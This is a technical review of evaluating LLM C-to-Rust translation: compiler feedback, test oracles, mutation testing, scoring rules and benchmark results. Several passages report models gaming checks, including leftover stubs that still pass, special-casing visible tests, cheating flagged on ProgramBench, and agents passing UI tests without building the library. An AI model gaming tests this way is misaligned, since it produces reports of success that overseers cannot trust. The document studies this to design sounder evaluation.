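Khatry and colleagues sorted the errors in their models' translations by kind and counted the projects in which each kind occurred. One project often had several kinds. The table gives the percentage of projects before and after three rounds of repair:

| Model | Type mismatch | Borrowing | Missing names | Unfinished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 30 → 8 | 42 → 9 | 13 → 2 | 14 → 11 |
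| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 → 4 | 18 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 44 → 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 → 22 | 27 → 6 | 23 → 16 | 37 → 55 |
| GPT-4o | 48 → 12 | 35 → 20 | 25 → 10 | 20 → 26 |

A mismatch might be a function that returns the wrong type, or a call from a test or another file that doesn't fit. The borrowing category also includes wrong or missing lifetimes. Borrowing errors were at first the most common problem for o1, the strongest model in the study. Repair removed most of them, so a model can evidently use an error message that identifies the conflicting lines.

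Repair hardly reduced the amount of unfinished code, and for three of these models the amount increased. Usually the model had reached its output limit partway through a file, and compiler messages don't raise that limit. Sometimes the model left a comment that a function could be done "similarly" instead of writing the function.

Unfinished code also makes the other columns hard to compare. If a file breaks off mid-function, the compiler may stop at the syntax error and never check the types. The clearest case is QwQ-2 32B, a small open model that left unfinished code in 94% of projects. It had borrow errors in only 2% but solved none. Unfinished code may also partly explain Claude 3.7's low figures for mismatches and borrow errors.

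An untouched stub causes no compiler error, so if a model leaves `unimplemented!()` in a function that no test calls, the project still builds and passes its tests. Anyone who uses the acceptance rule should also search the submitted code for leftover stubs, which takes one line of script.

### Compiling while the model is still writing

The compiler normally checks a file only after the model has finished writing it, and by then the model may have built a lot of code on an early mistake. *Generative Compilation* analysed 961 faulty files and found a median of 89 lines between the first error and the end of the file. One mistake can also cause many others. Reports on finished files contained 13.8 error messages on average, and some translation reports contained several hundred.

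Constrained decoding, an older approach, blocks any token (a short piece of text that the model emits) that would make a valid program impossible. In `summary`, it would have to block the dot in `tag.starts_with`. The model would then have to continue as if `tag` were the beginning of some other name. It would get no explanation and couldn't go back to repair the line that defines `tag`. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which closed models don't generally offer, and a checker for partial programs. Nobody has built such a checker for constrained decoding in Rust, whose compiler has more than 600,000 lines of code for this kind of analysis.

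*Generative Compilation* instead turns the partial program into a complete one and gives it to the ordinary compiler:

1. The model streams its text, and the system takes the latest partial file.
2. A component called a sealor keeps the finished statements, simplifies the unfinished one, puts placeholders where code is missing and closes the open brackets.
3. The compiler checks the result. The system ignores errors that later code could still cure, such as a call to a function that the model hasn't defined yet.
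4. If an error remains, the system translates its line numbers back to the model's own text and sends both to the model, which starts the file again.

Suppose the model has written `summary` as far as `let urgent = tag.` and no further. The sealed version is:

```rust
fn summary(msg: &mut String) -> String {
    let tag = &msg[..HEADER];
    msg.drain(..HEADER);
    &tag;
    hole()
}
```

The line `&tag;` preserves the fact that the code uses `tag` after `drain`, so the compiler reports the borrow error immediately. The placeholder is a function that fits any type:

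```rust
const fn hole<T>() -> T { panic!() }
```

This resembles the stub trick, with one refinement. A bare `panic!()` would also satisfy the type checker, but the compiler treats the code after it as unreachable and relaxes the borrow rules there. Calling `hole()` keeps those rules in force because its signature declares a return value, which hides the panic from the compiler. The sealor uses a bare `panic!()` where the rules should be relaxed, such as at the end of an unfinished loop body. The loop may have moved a value that a later line will put back, and without the bare `panic!()` the compiler would report an error because the value would be missing on the second iteration.

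The main design requirement is to avoid false alarms. Write $c$ for the partial program and $cw$ for the same program with a continuation $w$ added. Then

$$cw \text{ compiles for some } w \implies \mathrm{seal}(c) \text{ compiles}.$$

If the sealed program fails, no continuation can save the partial one and the model should go back. The design does not require the converse, which would mean detecting every dead end immediately. A later check will catch a missed error, whereas a false alarm makes the model throw away good code. The researchers used the proof checker Lean to prove the first claim for Featherweight Rust, a small model of the language. They also proved the converse there for points immediately after a complete statement. For full Rust, they argue informally for each language construct.

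They then tested seven models on the 20 hard CRUST-Bench projects, with two attempts per task. Each model translated one file at a time, and the tests ran with reference solutions in place of the other files. This makes the task easier than translating a whole project, so the scores aren't comparable with CRUST-Bench's own. The three settings were no compiler feedback, feedback on finished files only, and feedback during generation as well, with a budget of 20 restarts for translation. Each cell lists the results in that order:

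| Model | Passed the tests (%) | Failed to compile (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.0 / 61.0 / 62.3 | 51.8 / 7.5 / 2.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 35.5 / 61.0 / 61.8 | 46.1 / 3.9 / 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.7 / 50.4 / 52.2 | 61.4 / 14.0 / 10.5 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 23.7 / 39.9 / 53.9 | 65.8 / 38.6 / 11.0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 25.4 / 51.3 / 50.4 | 60.5 / 17.1 / 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 23.2 / 54.8 / 53.1 | 64.5 / 13.2 / 12.7 |
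| Qwen 3.5 9B | 8.3 / 30.3 / 33.3 | 85.5 / 36.0 / 35.1 |

Ordinary compiler feedback, given after the code is written, raised the average pass rate from about 25% to 50%. Feedback during generation added less than three points, and less than one when Kimi is excluded. Its effect on speed was clearer. Across this task and another on recently changed Rust libraries, it cut the average time added by compiler feedback from 233 seconds to 135, mainly for models that needed many restarts.

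The table also shows roughly how much the compiler misses. With feedback during generation, over 98% of GPT-5.3 Codex's files compiled but fewer than 62% passed the tests, so more than a third compiled but failed the tests. Averaged over the seven models, about 65% of the files that compiled without feedback passed, compared with 60% of those that compiled with it. Compiler feedback therefore produces many more files that compile, but does not make a file that compiles more likely to be correct.

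### Weaker and stronger signatures

Python annotations can describe `common` as taking two lists of integers and returning another, but Python doesn't enforce them at runtime, so a team has to run a separate type checker to check them. TypeScript checks types before it produces JavaScript, although a programmer can turn off checking for a value by giving it the type `any`. Neither language has a counterpart to the borrow checker.

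Contracts allow stronger checks by stating part of a function's behaviour. *Kani* (2026) describes a tool that tries to prove such contracts for Rust code. A contract for `common` might require each value in the result to be smaller than the next. The version that keeps duplicates would violate this contract by returning `[1, 1]`, even though that result has the right type. Kani checks the contract against the function's body before using the contract in other proofs.

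Kani also lets users replace a function with a handwritten stub, for example when the real code isn't available. It compares only the two functions' parameter types, return types and number of generic parameters, and assumes that the stub behaves like the original. Any proof that uses the stub holds only if that assumption is true.

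## Building a test suite and measuring what it catches

Tests have to catch the wrong answers that the compiler lets through. Each test needs an input and an oracle, which is the source of the correct output for that input. For `common`, the oracle was a person who worked out that the answer should be `[2, 3]`. Working out answers by hand takes too long for a whole project, so most suites get them from existing tests or from the original program.

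### Where tests come from

The original project's tests are a natural starting point. The C projects in CRUST-Bench have 76 test cases on average, and Khatry and colleagues rewrote the calls to fit the Rust interfaces. The developers who wrote those tests knew what the program was for and probably which parts had failed before. But their tests have gaps, which remain in the adapted suite, and the person who adapts a test can weaken it by accident.

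Another approach is to record what the original program does. DARPA's TRACTOR programme stores each recording as a test vector, a small file of named fields. The main fields, as *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* lists them, are:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `argv`, `stdin`, `env` | Command-line arguments, input text and environment variables |
| `stdout`, `stderr` | Expected output and expected error messages |
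| `rc` | Expected return code |
| `lib_state_in`, `lib_state_out` | For a library, the values to pass in and the values to expect back |
| `has_ub` | A description of any undefined behaviour that the input triggers |

If `common` were a library function, a simplified vector might be:

```json
{
  "lib_state_in":  { "a": [5, 3, 2, 8], "b": [3, 2] },
  "lib_state_out": { "result": [2, 3] }
}
```

A short program called a harness turns these values into a call to either the C or the Rust library. TRACTOR's evaluators run the vectors on the C program whenever somebody proposes a change to the collection, which exposes any wrong expected value. They can also write the expected output as a pattern, so a translation doesn't fail because of a difference in the last digit of a decimal number. For programs that work with files, a longer format adds a set-up script and an archive of the files the program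 should create, change or delete.

TRACTOR's evaluators choose the inputs for these vectors by hand or with a language model. A script can generate far more inputs, run the original and the translation on each one, and compare their outputs. This method, called differential testing, doesn't require anyone to write down the expected answers. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, used it on the published output of eleven translation systems. For functions on integers, the scripts tested the ends of each argument's range, powers of two and their neighbours, and some values in between. For command-line programs, they tested options singly and in pairs on files that were empty, binary or very large, with up to 3,000 cases per program.

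When the original program is the oracle, its bugs count as correct behavior. In one library, Hassnain found a function that was wrong in the original C but correct in the Rust translation, and had to count the difference as a translation defect.

Tests can instead come from a written specification. A person or a model writes them without looking at the code, so a bug in the code can't influence the expected answers. This also works for a new program with no original. However, the specification usually leaves some details open, and the test writer has to guess them.

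### Undefined behaviour in the original

With undefined behaviour, the original's output can depend on how the compiler built it. Take this function:

```c
int grows(int x) { return x + 1 > x; }
```

If `x` is the largest possible `int`, the addition overflows, which is undefined behaviour for signed integers in C. Without optimisation, the sum may wrap round to a negative number and the program may return 0. An optimising compiler may assume that overflow never happens and produce a program that returns 1, in which case no translation can match both builds.

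TRACTOR settles this by requiring the Rust to match the C program as compiled with Clang on the evaluation machine. However, the automated scorer skips every vector with a `has_ub` entry, and the evaluators assess those cases separately and informally. The rule therefore affects automated scores only where an input triggers undefined behaviour that nobody has noticed.

Hassnain leaves such inputs out altogether. A difference between the C and the Rust counts only if the C program passes three checks on that input:

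1. Two sanitizers, which are tools that add run-time checks for memory errors and other undefined behaviour, report nothing under either of two compilers.
2. The program gives the same result at three levels of optimisation.
3. It gives the same result whether the compiler treats the type `char` as signed or unsigned, a choice that C leaves to the compiler.

The second check exists because sanitizers can miss reads of uninitialised memory. Even so, the sanitizers missed one program that read leftover data from the stack, and Hassnain had to exclude it by hand. The rule can also be too strict. One Rust translation of `uniq`, which removes repeated lines, crashes, but the crash doesn't count because the C version adds zero to a null pointer whenever it reads input. That operation is harmless on ordinary machines but undefined in the 2017 C standard.

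For scoring a translator, leaving these inputs out still seems fairer than requiring it to reproduce an accident of one build.

Generated inputs can be invalid in safer languages too. For instance, a Python function may make sense only for positive numbers. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote conditions, such as `assert n > 0`, for 83 of HumanEval's 164 problems, and their generator discarded any input that broke one.

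### Line coverage

The simplest measure of a test suite is line coverage, the share of a program's executable lines that run during the tests. If a line never runs, the tests can't reveal a mistake in it. But a line can run without any test checking its effect.

The test `common(&[5, 3, 2, 8], &[3, 2])` runs every line of the tidy version of `common`, so coverage is 100%. It is also 100% for the version that lacks `out.dedup()`, because coverage only counts lines that exist. Deleting the assertion but keeping the call wouldn't lower coverage either. Branch coverage is somewhat stricter, since it measures whether the tests took both outcomes of each condition, but it has the same weakness.

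*Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (Tufano, McClure and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap using 90 bugs that Google's developers had already fixed. The researchers removed the existing tests and had a coding agent write new ones for the fixed code. The new tests ran about 75% of the lines in the relevant files, but when the researchers put the old bugs back, the tests from a single run caught only 37% of them on average.

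CRUST-Bench reports an average coverage of 67% for the C tests running on the C code. This figure comes from only 25 of the 100 projects, chosen from those that the coverage tool could handle. The adapted Rust tests may cover more or less of a translation. Part of the shortfall is harmless, because some of the lines that never ran belong to example programs and small driver files that call the main code.

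Khatry and colleagues argue that the suites are good enough anyway. In their experiments, models rarely made isolated mistakes. When several functions used the same data type, a model usually got all of them right or all of them wrong. If that holds, the result of testing one function is good evidence about the others. But the argument is partly circular, since an isolated mistake in a function that no test calls would not have shown up in their results. It also rests on experiments with early 2025 models, which failed most of the projects. Hassnain found isolated mistakes in other systems' translations, such as a function that should append the first few bytes of a text but ignores the length and appends all of it.

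### Planting bugs

Mutation testing measures whether the tests notice mistakes. As *Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes the classical method, developers make small changes to a working program and run the suite on each changed copy, called a mutant. Typical changes swap `<` for `<=` or shift a constant by one. A mutant that behaves exactly like the original on every input is equivalent to it, and no test could catch it, so it doesn't count:

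$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{planted bugs caught}}{\text{planted bugs that are not equivalent}}$$

Here are four mutants of the tidy `common`, with the first of the three original tests that catches each:

| Change | Caught by |
|---|---|
| `b.contains(x)` becomes `!b.contains(x)` | The test with an empty second list |
| Delete `out.sort()` | The test that expects `[2, 3]` |
| Delete `out.dedup()` | Nothing |
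| `out.sort()` becomes `out.sort_unstable()` | Nothing, because the mutant is equivalent |

An unstable sort may swap equal elements, which makes no difference for integers. The score is therefore 2 out of 3, or 67%, even though the suite has full line coverage. The author can also use the surviving mutant to decide which test to add. A test with a repeated value, such as `common(&[1, 1, 2], &[1])`, raises the score to 100%.

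In a real project, somebody has to judge which survivors are equivalent, and no program can do this reliably in every case. Counting every survivor as a miss is simpler and makes the score a lower bound. Some researchers don't count a mutant as caught if it merely crashes, because the crash doesn't prove that an assertion checked anything. For an acceptance rule, a crash should count, since the rule would reject that program.

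The method requires a correct program to plant bugs in, which for Rust tests means a finished translation. Recorded vectors also run on the C program, so an author can plant the bugs there before any translation exists.

Few C-to-Rust papers measure their checks this way. Hassnain did so for the harnesses in the re-test, which caught 20% to 91% of planted bugs, depending on the system under test. In the weakest case, most of the missed bugs were in code that the inputs never reached.

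### What a pass is worth

A mutation score helps estimate how likely an accepted program is to be correct. Suppose a suite tests 200 programs, half of them correct, and correct programs always pass. If the suite catches 60% of the wrong ones, 100 correct and 40 wrong programs pass, so a program that passes has a 71% chance (100 in 140) of being correct. If the suite catches 90%, only 10 wrong programs pass and the chance rises to 91%.

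This is Bayes' rule. Write $p$ for the share of programs that are correct before testing and $c$ for the share of wrong programs that the suite catches:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p}{p + (1 - p)(1 - c)}$$

The answer depends heavily on $p$:

| Correct before testing | Suite catches 60% | Suite catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 53% |
| 50% | 71% | 91% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

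A suite that is adequate for a strong model can therefore be of little use for a weak one. If a model is right one time in ten and the suite catches 90% of its wrong programs, only slightly more than half of the programs that pass are correct.

Using the mutation score for $c$ assumes that planted bugs resemble the real mistakes in the submitted programs, which may not be true. A planted wrong operator often spoils many outputs, while a model's mistake may affect only rare inputs. But a bad translation can contain several bugs, which makes it easier to catch than a mutant with only one. The calculation also assumes that the model has not revised its code against the same tests, because revision removes the mistakes that the suite can catch.

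### Planted bugs and real ones

A 2023 experiment allows a rough check of this assumption. HumanEval had only a handful of tests per problem, so Liu and colleagues built a system called EvalPlus to add more. ChatGPT proposed about 30 inputs for each problem, and a program then made small random changes to these to produce up to 1,000 more. A number might go up or down by one, and a list might lose, gain or repeat an item. Repeating an item could turn `[6, 8, 1]` into `[6, 8, 1, 1]`, which would catch the version of `common` that keeps duplicates.

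Liu and colleagues planned to use HumanEval's reference solutions to supply the expected answers for the tests, but 18 of the 164 solutions were faulty. One rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date because its code was missing a pair of brackets. They rewrote the solutions before using them.

The new suite averaged 764 tests per problem. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the old suite, beat it on the new one with 64.6% and 67.1%. All these models are long out of date, but small suites can still inflate scores and misrank models.

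Liu and colleagues also looked for much smaller suites that would do the same job. They kept the original tests and added only as many new ones as they needed to match the full suite on some measure. In GPT-4's case, the full suite had exposed 20 wrong solutions that the original tests accepted. The scores for the smaller suites imply these results:

| Suite | Tests per problem | How many of the 20 it caught |
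|---|---|---|
| Matches the full suite's branch coverage | 11.3 | 4 |
| Catches the same planted bugs | 11.4 | 9 |
| Catches the same wrong solutions by other models | 13.8 | 16 |
| Meets all three conditions | 16.1 | 17 |

So a suite with the same mutation score as the full one missed 11 of 20 real mistakes. This result comes from one old model writing short Python functions, and the exact shares would differ elsewhere. Still, it suggests that a mutation score can overestimate $c$, and that wrong programs from other models make better planted bugs than swapped operators do. An author with several models available could collect their wrong programs for this purpose with little effort.

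More recent evidence supports mutation scores, at least for comparing models. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 models write over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. The models saw the fixed code, and a suite counted as detecting a bug if one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one. Across models, the average mutation score had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of real bugs detected, and average branch coverage correlated equally well. Among collections of suites from a single model, both correlations were weak. Mutation scores can therefore help in choosing a model to write tests, but they are much less useful for predicting which of its suites will catch more bugs.

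### Tests that models write

Models now write many test suites, and the quality of those suites depends heavily on what the models work from. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models the buggy code instead of the fixed code, coverage no longer indicated which suites would find the bug. A model that reads faulty code may mistake the fault for intended behaviour. One method in the study should have reported that two pieces of text were equal even if Java stored them as different types. The buggy version returned false, and the model wrote a test that required false. The same could happen if a model mistranslates a C function into Rust and then writes tests from its translation.

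Models also favour ordinary inputs. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 test files that four models wrote for 895 complex Java functions. Where a function could receive a negative number, the working tests included one only 24% of the time. They included an empty string or list 39% of the time and a null value 35%, compared with over 93% for true and false. The researchers also deleted the code inside each error handler to see whether a test would fail, and one did in only about one case in ten. Simple functions had gaps too, so difficult code doesn't fully explain them. A single overall score would not show which kinds of input are missing.

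About 4% of the files failed because the model had written a wrong expected value. The original function exposed these mistakes, but without it, such a test would reject correct code.

One remedy is to have the model write down what the code should do before it writes any tests. Tufano and colleagues compared their ordinary agent with one that first listed the conditions each function requires and guarantees. Over five runs per bug, the agent that wrote the list caught 63% of the 90 bugs, and the ordinary agent caught 53%. In a single run they caught 41% and 37%, a difference that could be due to chance. The list helped mainly when it mentioned the behaviour the bug had broken. Those runs caught the bug 55% of the time, compared with 19% for the others. Even with the right condition on the list, agents often missed the bug because they chose inputs that were too simple or didn't test the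 case.

In that study, the agent could read the code. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) hid the implementation and gave agents a written requirement and the signatures of the functions to test. The benchmark has 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects, each with a test written by the project's developers. The best agent wrote a test that passed on the real program for 83% of the requirements, but only 34% of its tests both passed and caught every planted bug that the developers' test caught.

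Switching the same agent to a stronger model, GPT-6 Sol, didn't close the gap. It raised the cost almost fivefold and lowered the second figure to 31%. In at least 90% of the cases where a test passed but missed some of those planted bugs, the requirement had an ambiguous set-up or didn't state the expected result.

None of these four studies includes Rust, but translation has an advantage over the task in the last study, because running the C program gives the results that a written requirement leaves out. It makes sense to have a model propose inputs, with explicit instructions to include empty, negative and invalid ones, and to use the C program's outputs as the expected results.

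## Running the checks: scoring, repair and what the model is shown

An evaluator applies the acceptance rule to each submission by first checking that it conforms to the interface, which takes the least computation, then building it and running the tests.

Rust compiles a library as a unit, so one borrow error in one file prevents every test from running. A project with 30 correct functions and one function that doesn't compile gets the same test results as an empty project.

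The build covers much of the conformance check, because a test that calls `common` won't compile if the function is missing or has the wrong type. It doesn't cover a function that neither the tests nor the rest of the project calls. A model could drop such a function or change its signature, and the project would still build and pass. Khatry and colleagues require conformance and tell the model not to change any signature, but they report only build and test rates, and their paper doesn't describe a separate check for functions that no test calls. An evaluator can add one with a single line per function:

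```rust
const _: fn(&[i32], &[i32]) -> Vec<i32> = common;
```

This assigns the function to an unused constant of the required type. It compiles only if `common` exists and fits that type, so it fails if the model's version returns a set or is marked `unsafe`. A script can generate most of these lines from the interface, though generic functions need a concrete type filled in. The line doesn't check the function's body, so a leftover stub still passes.

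### All or nothing, or a share of the tests

CRUST-Bench accepts a project only if it passes every test, and *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* sets the same rule for test vectors. A benchmark can instead give credit for the share of tests passed. Vals AI, which publishes comparisons of models, reports three figures for ProgramBench: the percentage of tasks where the program passes every hidden test, the percentage where it passes at least 95% of them, and the average share passed.

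The choice can change a score considerably. *ORBIT* reports results on 13 of TRACTOR's hardest programs. The system passed every vector on nine of them, or 69%. It passed 75% of the vectors on one of the others, 62.5% on another and none on the last two, so on average it passed 80% of a program's vectors. The program that scored 75% copies its input to its output. The C version uses `fputs`, which stops at the first null byte, while the Rust version uses `write_all`, which writes everything. The 75% probably reflects how many of the vectors contain a null byte, which has little to do with how much of the program is right.

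Partial credit can also reward useless code. A version of `common` that always returns an empty list passes one of the three original tests and would score 33%. If one function has fifty tests and another has one, the average mostly measures the first.

All-or-nothing scoring has the opposite problem of penalizing larger projects. If each of 31 functions had an independent 98% chance of being right, the project would pass only 53% of the time. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the effect is smaller, but an all-or-nothing score can still hide a lot of progress on large projects. It is the better score for deciding whether to use a translation, because even one broken function has to be found and fixed by someone.

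Partial credit is most useful in training. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, trained a small model with this reward, where $N_{\text{err}}$ is the number of compiler errors:

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + N_{\text{err}}} + (\text{share of unit tests passed})$$

A program that compiles and passes half its tests scores 1.5. The training method generates several programs for the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every program in a group fails under an all-or-nothing reward, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from the group. With partial credit, a program with one compiler error scores higher than a program with ten.

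Feng and colleagues couldn't run whole repositories during training, so for these they replaced the share of tests passed with a measure of similarity to a reference translation. This measure has the same weakness as the scores that HumanEval was meant to replace. On their own benchmark, their trained 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.5% accuracy, slightly ahead of the 41.4% reached by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family without this training. Both models were used in the same translation system.

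### Several attempts

A model can write a different program each time it tries a task. The measure pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes. To estimate it, the HumanEval paper generates $n$ attempts per task, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counts the number $c$ that pass:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no passing program. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. If 3 of 10 attempts pass, pass@1 is 30%, and pass@5 is $1 - 21/252$, or 92%. Computing $1 - 0.7^5$ instead, which treats 30% as the exact success rate, gives 83% here and underestimates pass@5 on average.

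A high pass@5 helps a user only if there is a way to pick out the correct program. If the test suite is used to pick it, each extra attempt is also another chance for a wrong program to pass. Suppose a model can't solve a task at all, but 5% of its wrong programs pass the suite. After 20 attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them has passed.

CRUST-Bench uses pass@1, so a score is based on one attempt at each of 100 projects. Where a model allows it, Khatry and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely token each time. If we treat the projects as a random sample, a score of 15% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

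An evaluator can also use the same number of model calls to repair one attempt repeatedly instead of making several attempts. Khatry and colleagues compared the two approaches on ten projects, with six model calls per project. In one, the model wrote a single program and repaired it up to five times. In the other, it wrote three programs and repaired each once. Repairing a single program worked better with both models tested. They suggest that programs often need several rounds of repair because the compiler doesn't report all errors at once and repairs introduce new ones. The sample was small, and the model received only compiler messages as feedback for repairs.

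### The 2025 results on CRUST-Bench

For the main experiment, Khatry and colleagues let each model make one attempt and then gave it three rounds of repair. In one setting, the model received only compiler errors. In the other, it also received the test code and the failures. The model had to return complete files each time, and the instructions told it not to change the signatures or the tests. The table gives the number of projects, out of 100, that built and the number that passed all their tests. Each cell lists the results after one attempt, with compiler feedback, and with compiler and test feedback, in that order:

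| Model | Projects that built | Projects that passed |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 32 / 69 / 54 | 15 / 28 / 37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26 / 54 / 49 | 13 / 23 / 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 / 49 / 38 | 11 / 21 / 24 |
| o1 mini | 19 / 47 / 27 | 9 / 16 / 21 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 52 / 42 | 7 / 18 / 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 / 35 / 30 | 3 / 11 / 14 |

Of three smaller open models, one passed at most six projects and the others passed none.

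Of the projects that o1 got to build, 47% also passed the tests after one attempt, 41% with compiler feedback and 69% with test feedback. With compiler feedback, 37 more projects built but only 13 more passed, so roughly a third of the newly built projects were right. This makes sense because a compiler error may show which types conflict but not what the function should return.

With test feedback, nine more projects passed their tests, but 15 fewer compiled. Khatry and colleagues attribute the drop to the size of the changes. A failed test encourages the model to rewrite a function's logic, and the new code brings new type and borrow errors. With only three rounds of repair, a project that compiled early on can end up not compiling. The benchmark seems to score the last version, since scoring the latest version that compiled would have prevented most of the drop.

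The lower build rate doesn't matter under the acceptance rule, because a project that builds but fails a test is rejected anyway. But it inflates the 69% pass rate, which counts only projects that built. If the same 69 projects had still built, the 37 passes would be 54% of them.

A model can also use up its three rounds while it is still making progress. In the project `impcheck`, a model left out the file containing a hash table. In the first round it added the code but did not make the table copyable. In the second it fixed that, which exposed a missing method. In the third it wrote the method but broke the ownership rules. Overall, though, Khatry and colleagues saw little improvement beyond three rounds.

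They also tried SWE-agent, a system that lets a model browse and edit files and run the compiler and tests at any point. Starting from Claude 3.7's first attempts, it passed 14 projects with a budget of $1 per project, 32 with $2 and 21 with $4. The simple loop with test feedback also passed 32. Khatry and colleagues interpret the SWE-agent results as a plateau, but a larger budget shouldn't reduce the number of projects passed by 11. Single runs on this benchmark may vary a good deal more than the table suggests.

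### Later scores, on different subsets

Models have improved greatly since then, but later papers test parts of CRUST-Bench under their own conditions:

| Model and procedure | What it translated | Feedback | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, Khatry and colleagues | All 100 projects | Compiler errors and test failures | 37% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B with CRUST-Bench's procedure, as *ORBIT* reports | 24 projects, mostly large | Three rounds of repair | 25% |
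| Qwen3-Coder-480B within ORBIT | The same 24 projects | Compiler errors and test failures | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, *Generative Compilation* | Files from 20 hard projects | Compiler errors, including during generation | 62% |

The two middle rows are the most informative because they use the same model, projects and expert-written interfaces. CRUST-Bench's procedure passed 6 projects and ORBIT passed 22. ORBIT translates one function at a time, starting with those that don't depend on others, and gets the project to compile before it moves on. It also makes many more model calls. A score on this benchmark therefore measures the whole translation system, so a table that lists only model names can be misleading.

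The other rows can't be compared directly. Of ORBIT's 24 projects, 22 have more than 1,000 lines of C, while the full benchmark averages 958. *Generative Compilation* used hard projects but scored them file by file, which is easier. The closest result to a recent score on the full set comes from its selection step, where recent models solved around 80 projects without compiler feedback, compared with 15 for o1 on its first attempt.

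### TRACTOR's first battery

TRACTOR has published results for six research teams on Battery 01, a set of 150 C programs. According to *ORBIT*, which cites the programme's evaluation report, the teams' pass rates averaged 82.2% and ranged from 48.0% to 98.7%.

These scores are far above CRUST-Bench's from 2025, but the C is much easier to translate. According to *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, Battery 01 leaves out programs that allocate memory on the heap or run in parallel, and it tries to avoid patterns that fit badly with Rust's ownership rules. CRUST-Bench, by contrast, selected only projects that allocate memory dynamically. Battery 02 adds heap allocation, mutable data shared between parts of a program, and function pointers. It also comes with a project of roughly 100,000 lines, adapted from a library that implements the version-control system Git. Results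 on Battery 02 will be better evidence of how well translators handle ordinary C.

ORBIT's nine passes out of 13 also come from Battery 01. The paper compares this 69% with the teams' range on the full battery, which isn't a like-for-like comparison. On the same 13 programs, the paper's figures show that the six teams passed 38 of 78 attempts, or 49%, so ORBIT did better than the average team. Even this comparison somewhat favors ORBIT, because the evaluators identified these programs as hard from the six teams' failures, some of which may have been bad luck.

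### What the model sees

A test can measure a program or guide its author, and it becomes a weaker measure when it does both. The benchmarks differ in how much they reveal:

| Set-up | What the model sees of the scoring tests |
|---|---|
| TRACTOR | Nothing |
| *Building to the Test*, in two of its three conditions | Test names and whether each passes |
| CRUST-Bench with test feedback | The test code and the failures |
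| ORBIT on CRUST-Bench | The full test code, which an agent can run |

The CRUST-Bench paper is unclear about whether models see the tests on their first attempt. Khatry and colleagues write that each model receives the C code, the interface and the tests, but their printed prompt mentions only the C files and the interface. Therefore, o1 may or may not have seen the tests when it passed 15 projects on its first attempt. The 37 that it passed after test feedback certainly involved visible tests.

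TRACTOR keeps the tests physically separate from the translators. Its infrastructure gives each translator an archive with the C source and build files, collects the Rust code in another location, and then runs the test vectors. The programme also holds back some of the C programs. Teams received the public ones six months before the evaluation and could adjust their translators to them, so only the hidden programs can be used to measure how well a translator handles C that its team hadn't prepared for.

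Withholding tests is less of a handicap in translation than in most programming tasks, because a translator can still run the C program. ORBIT needed tests for its repair loop, so its developers wrote some by hand for the TRACTOR programs. The official test vectors remained hidden until final scoring.

Showing the tests doesn't necessarily produce worse code. Suppose a model sees that `common(&[1, 1, 2], &[1])` should return `[1]`. It might add the missing `out.dedup()`, which fixes every input with repeated values, or add a special case for only this input. Both changes pass the visible test. An evaluator can tell them apart by showing the model half of the tests and keeping the rest for scoring. If programs pass the visible half much more often than the hidden half, the model has fitted its code to the tests. CRUST-Bench's results don't include such a split, so they can't show how many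 of o1's nine extra passes were general fixes.

Hiding the test files may not be enough if an agent can find answers elsewhere. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) cites ProgramBench, whose evaluators flagged 20% to 36% of runs by stronger models for cheating.

### Passing the tests without building the library

Ma and colleagues also studied what happens when an agent can run the tests but not read them. They asked agents to rebuild a data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI, a collection of web page components. The original uses the React framework, and the agents had to reproduce its behaviour in a reusable library for another framework, Angular. The agents could read and run the original, so it served as a complete specification.

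The researchers wrote 222 tests that operate the table in a browser, for example by clicking a column header and checking the order of the rows. A library has no page of its own, so the tests need a demo application that uses it. When an agent ran the tests, it saw only their names and whether each passed.

In a second measurement, the researchers examined the four parts of the table that keep track of changing data: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each part, they checked whether the library contained a working implementation and whether the demo called it. An agent could pass the tests by writing the sorting code directly in the demo, but then other developers couldn't reuse it.

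The agents were two versions of GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and one with GPT-5.5. Each had three runs in each condition:

| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed, out of 222 | Library parts missing or unused, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Can run them, with advice not to treat them as the goal | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
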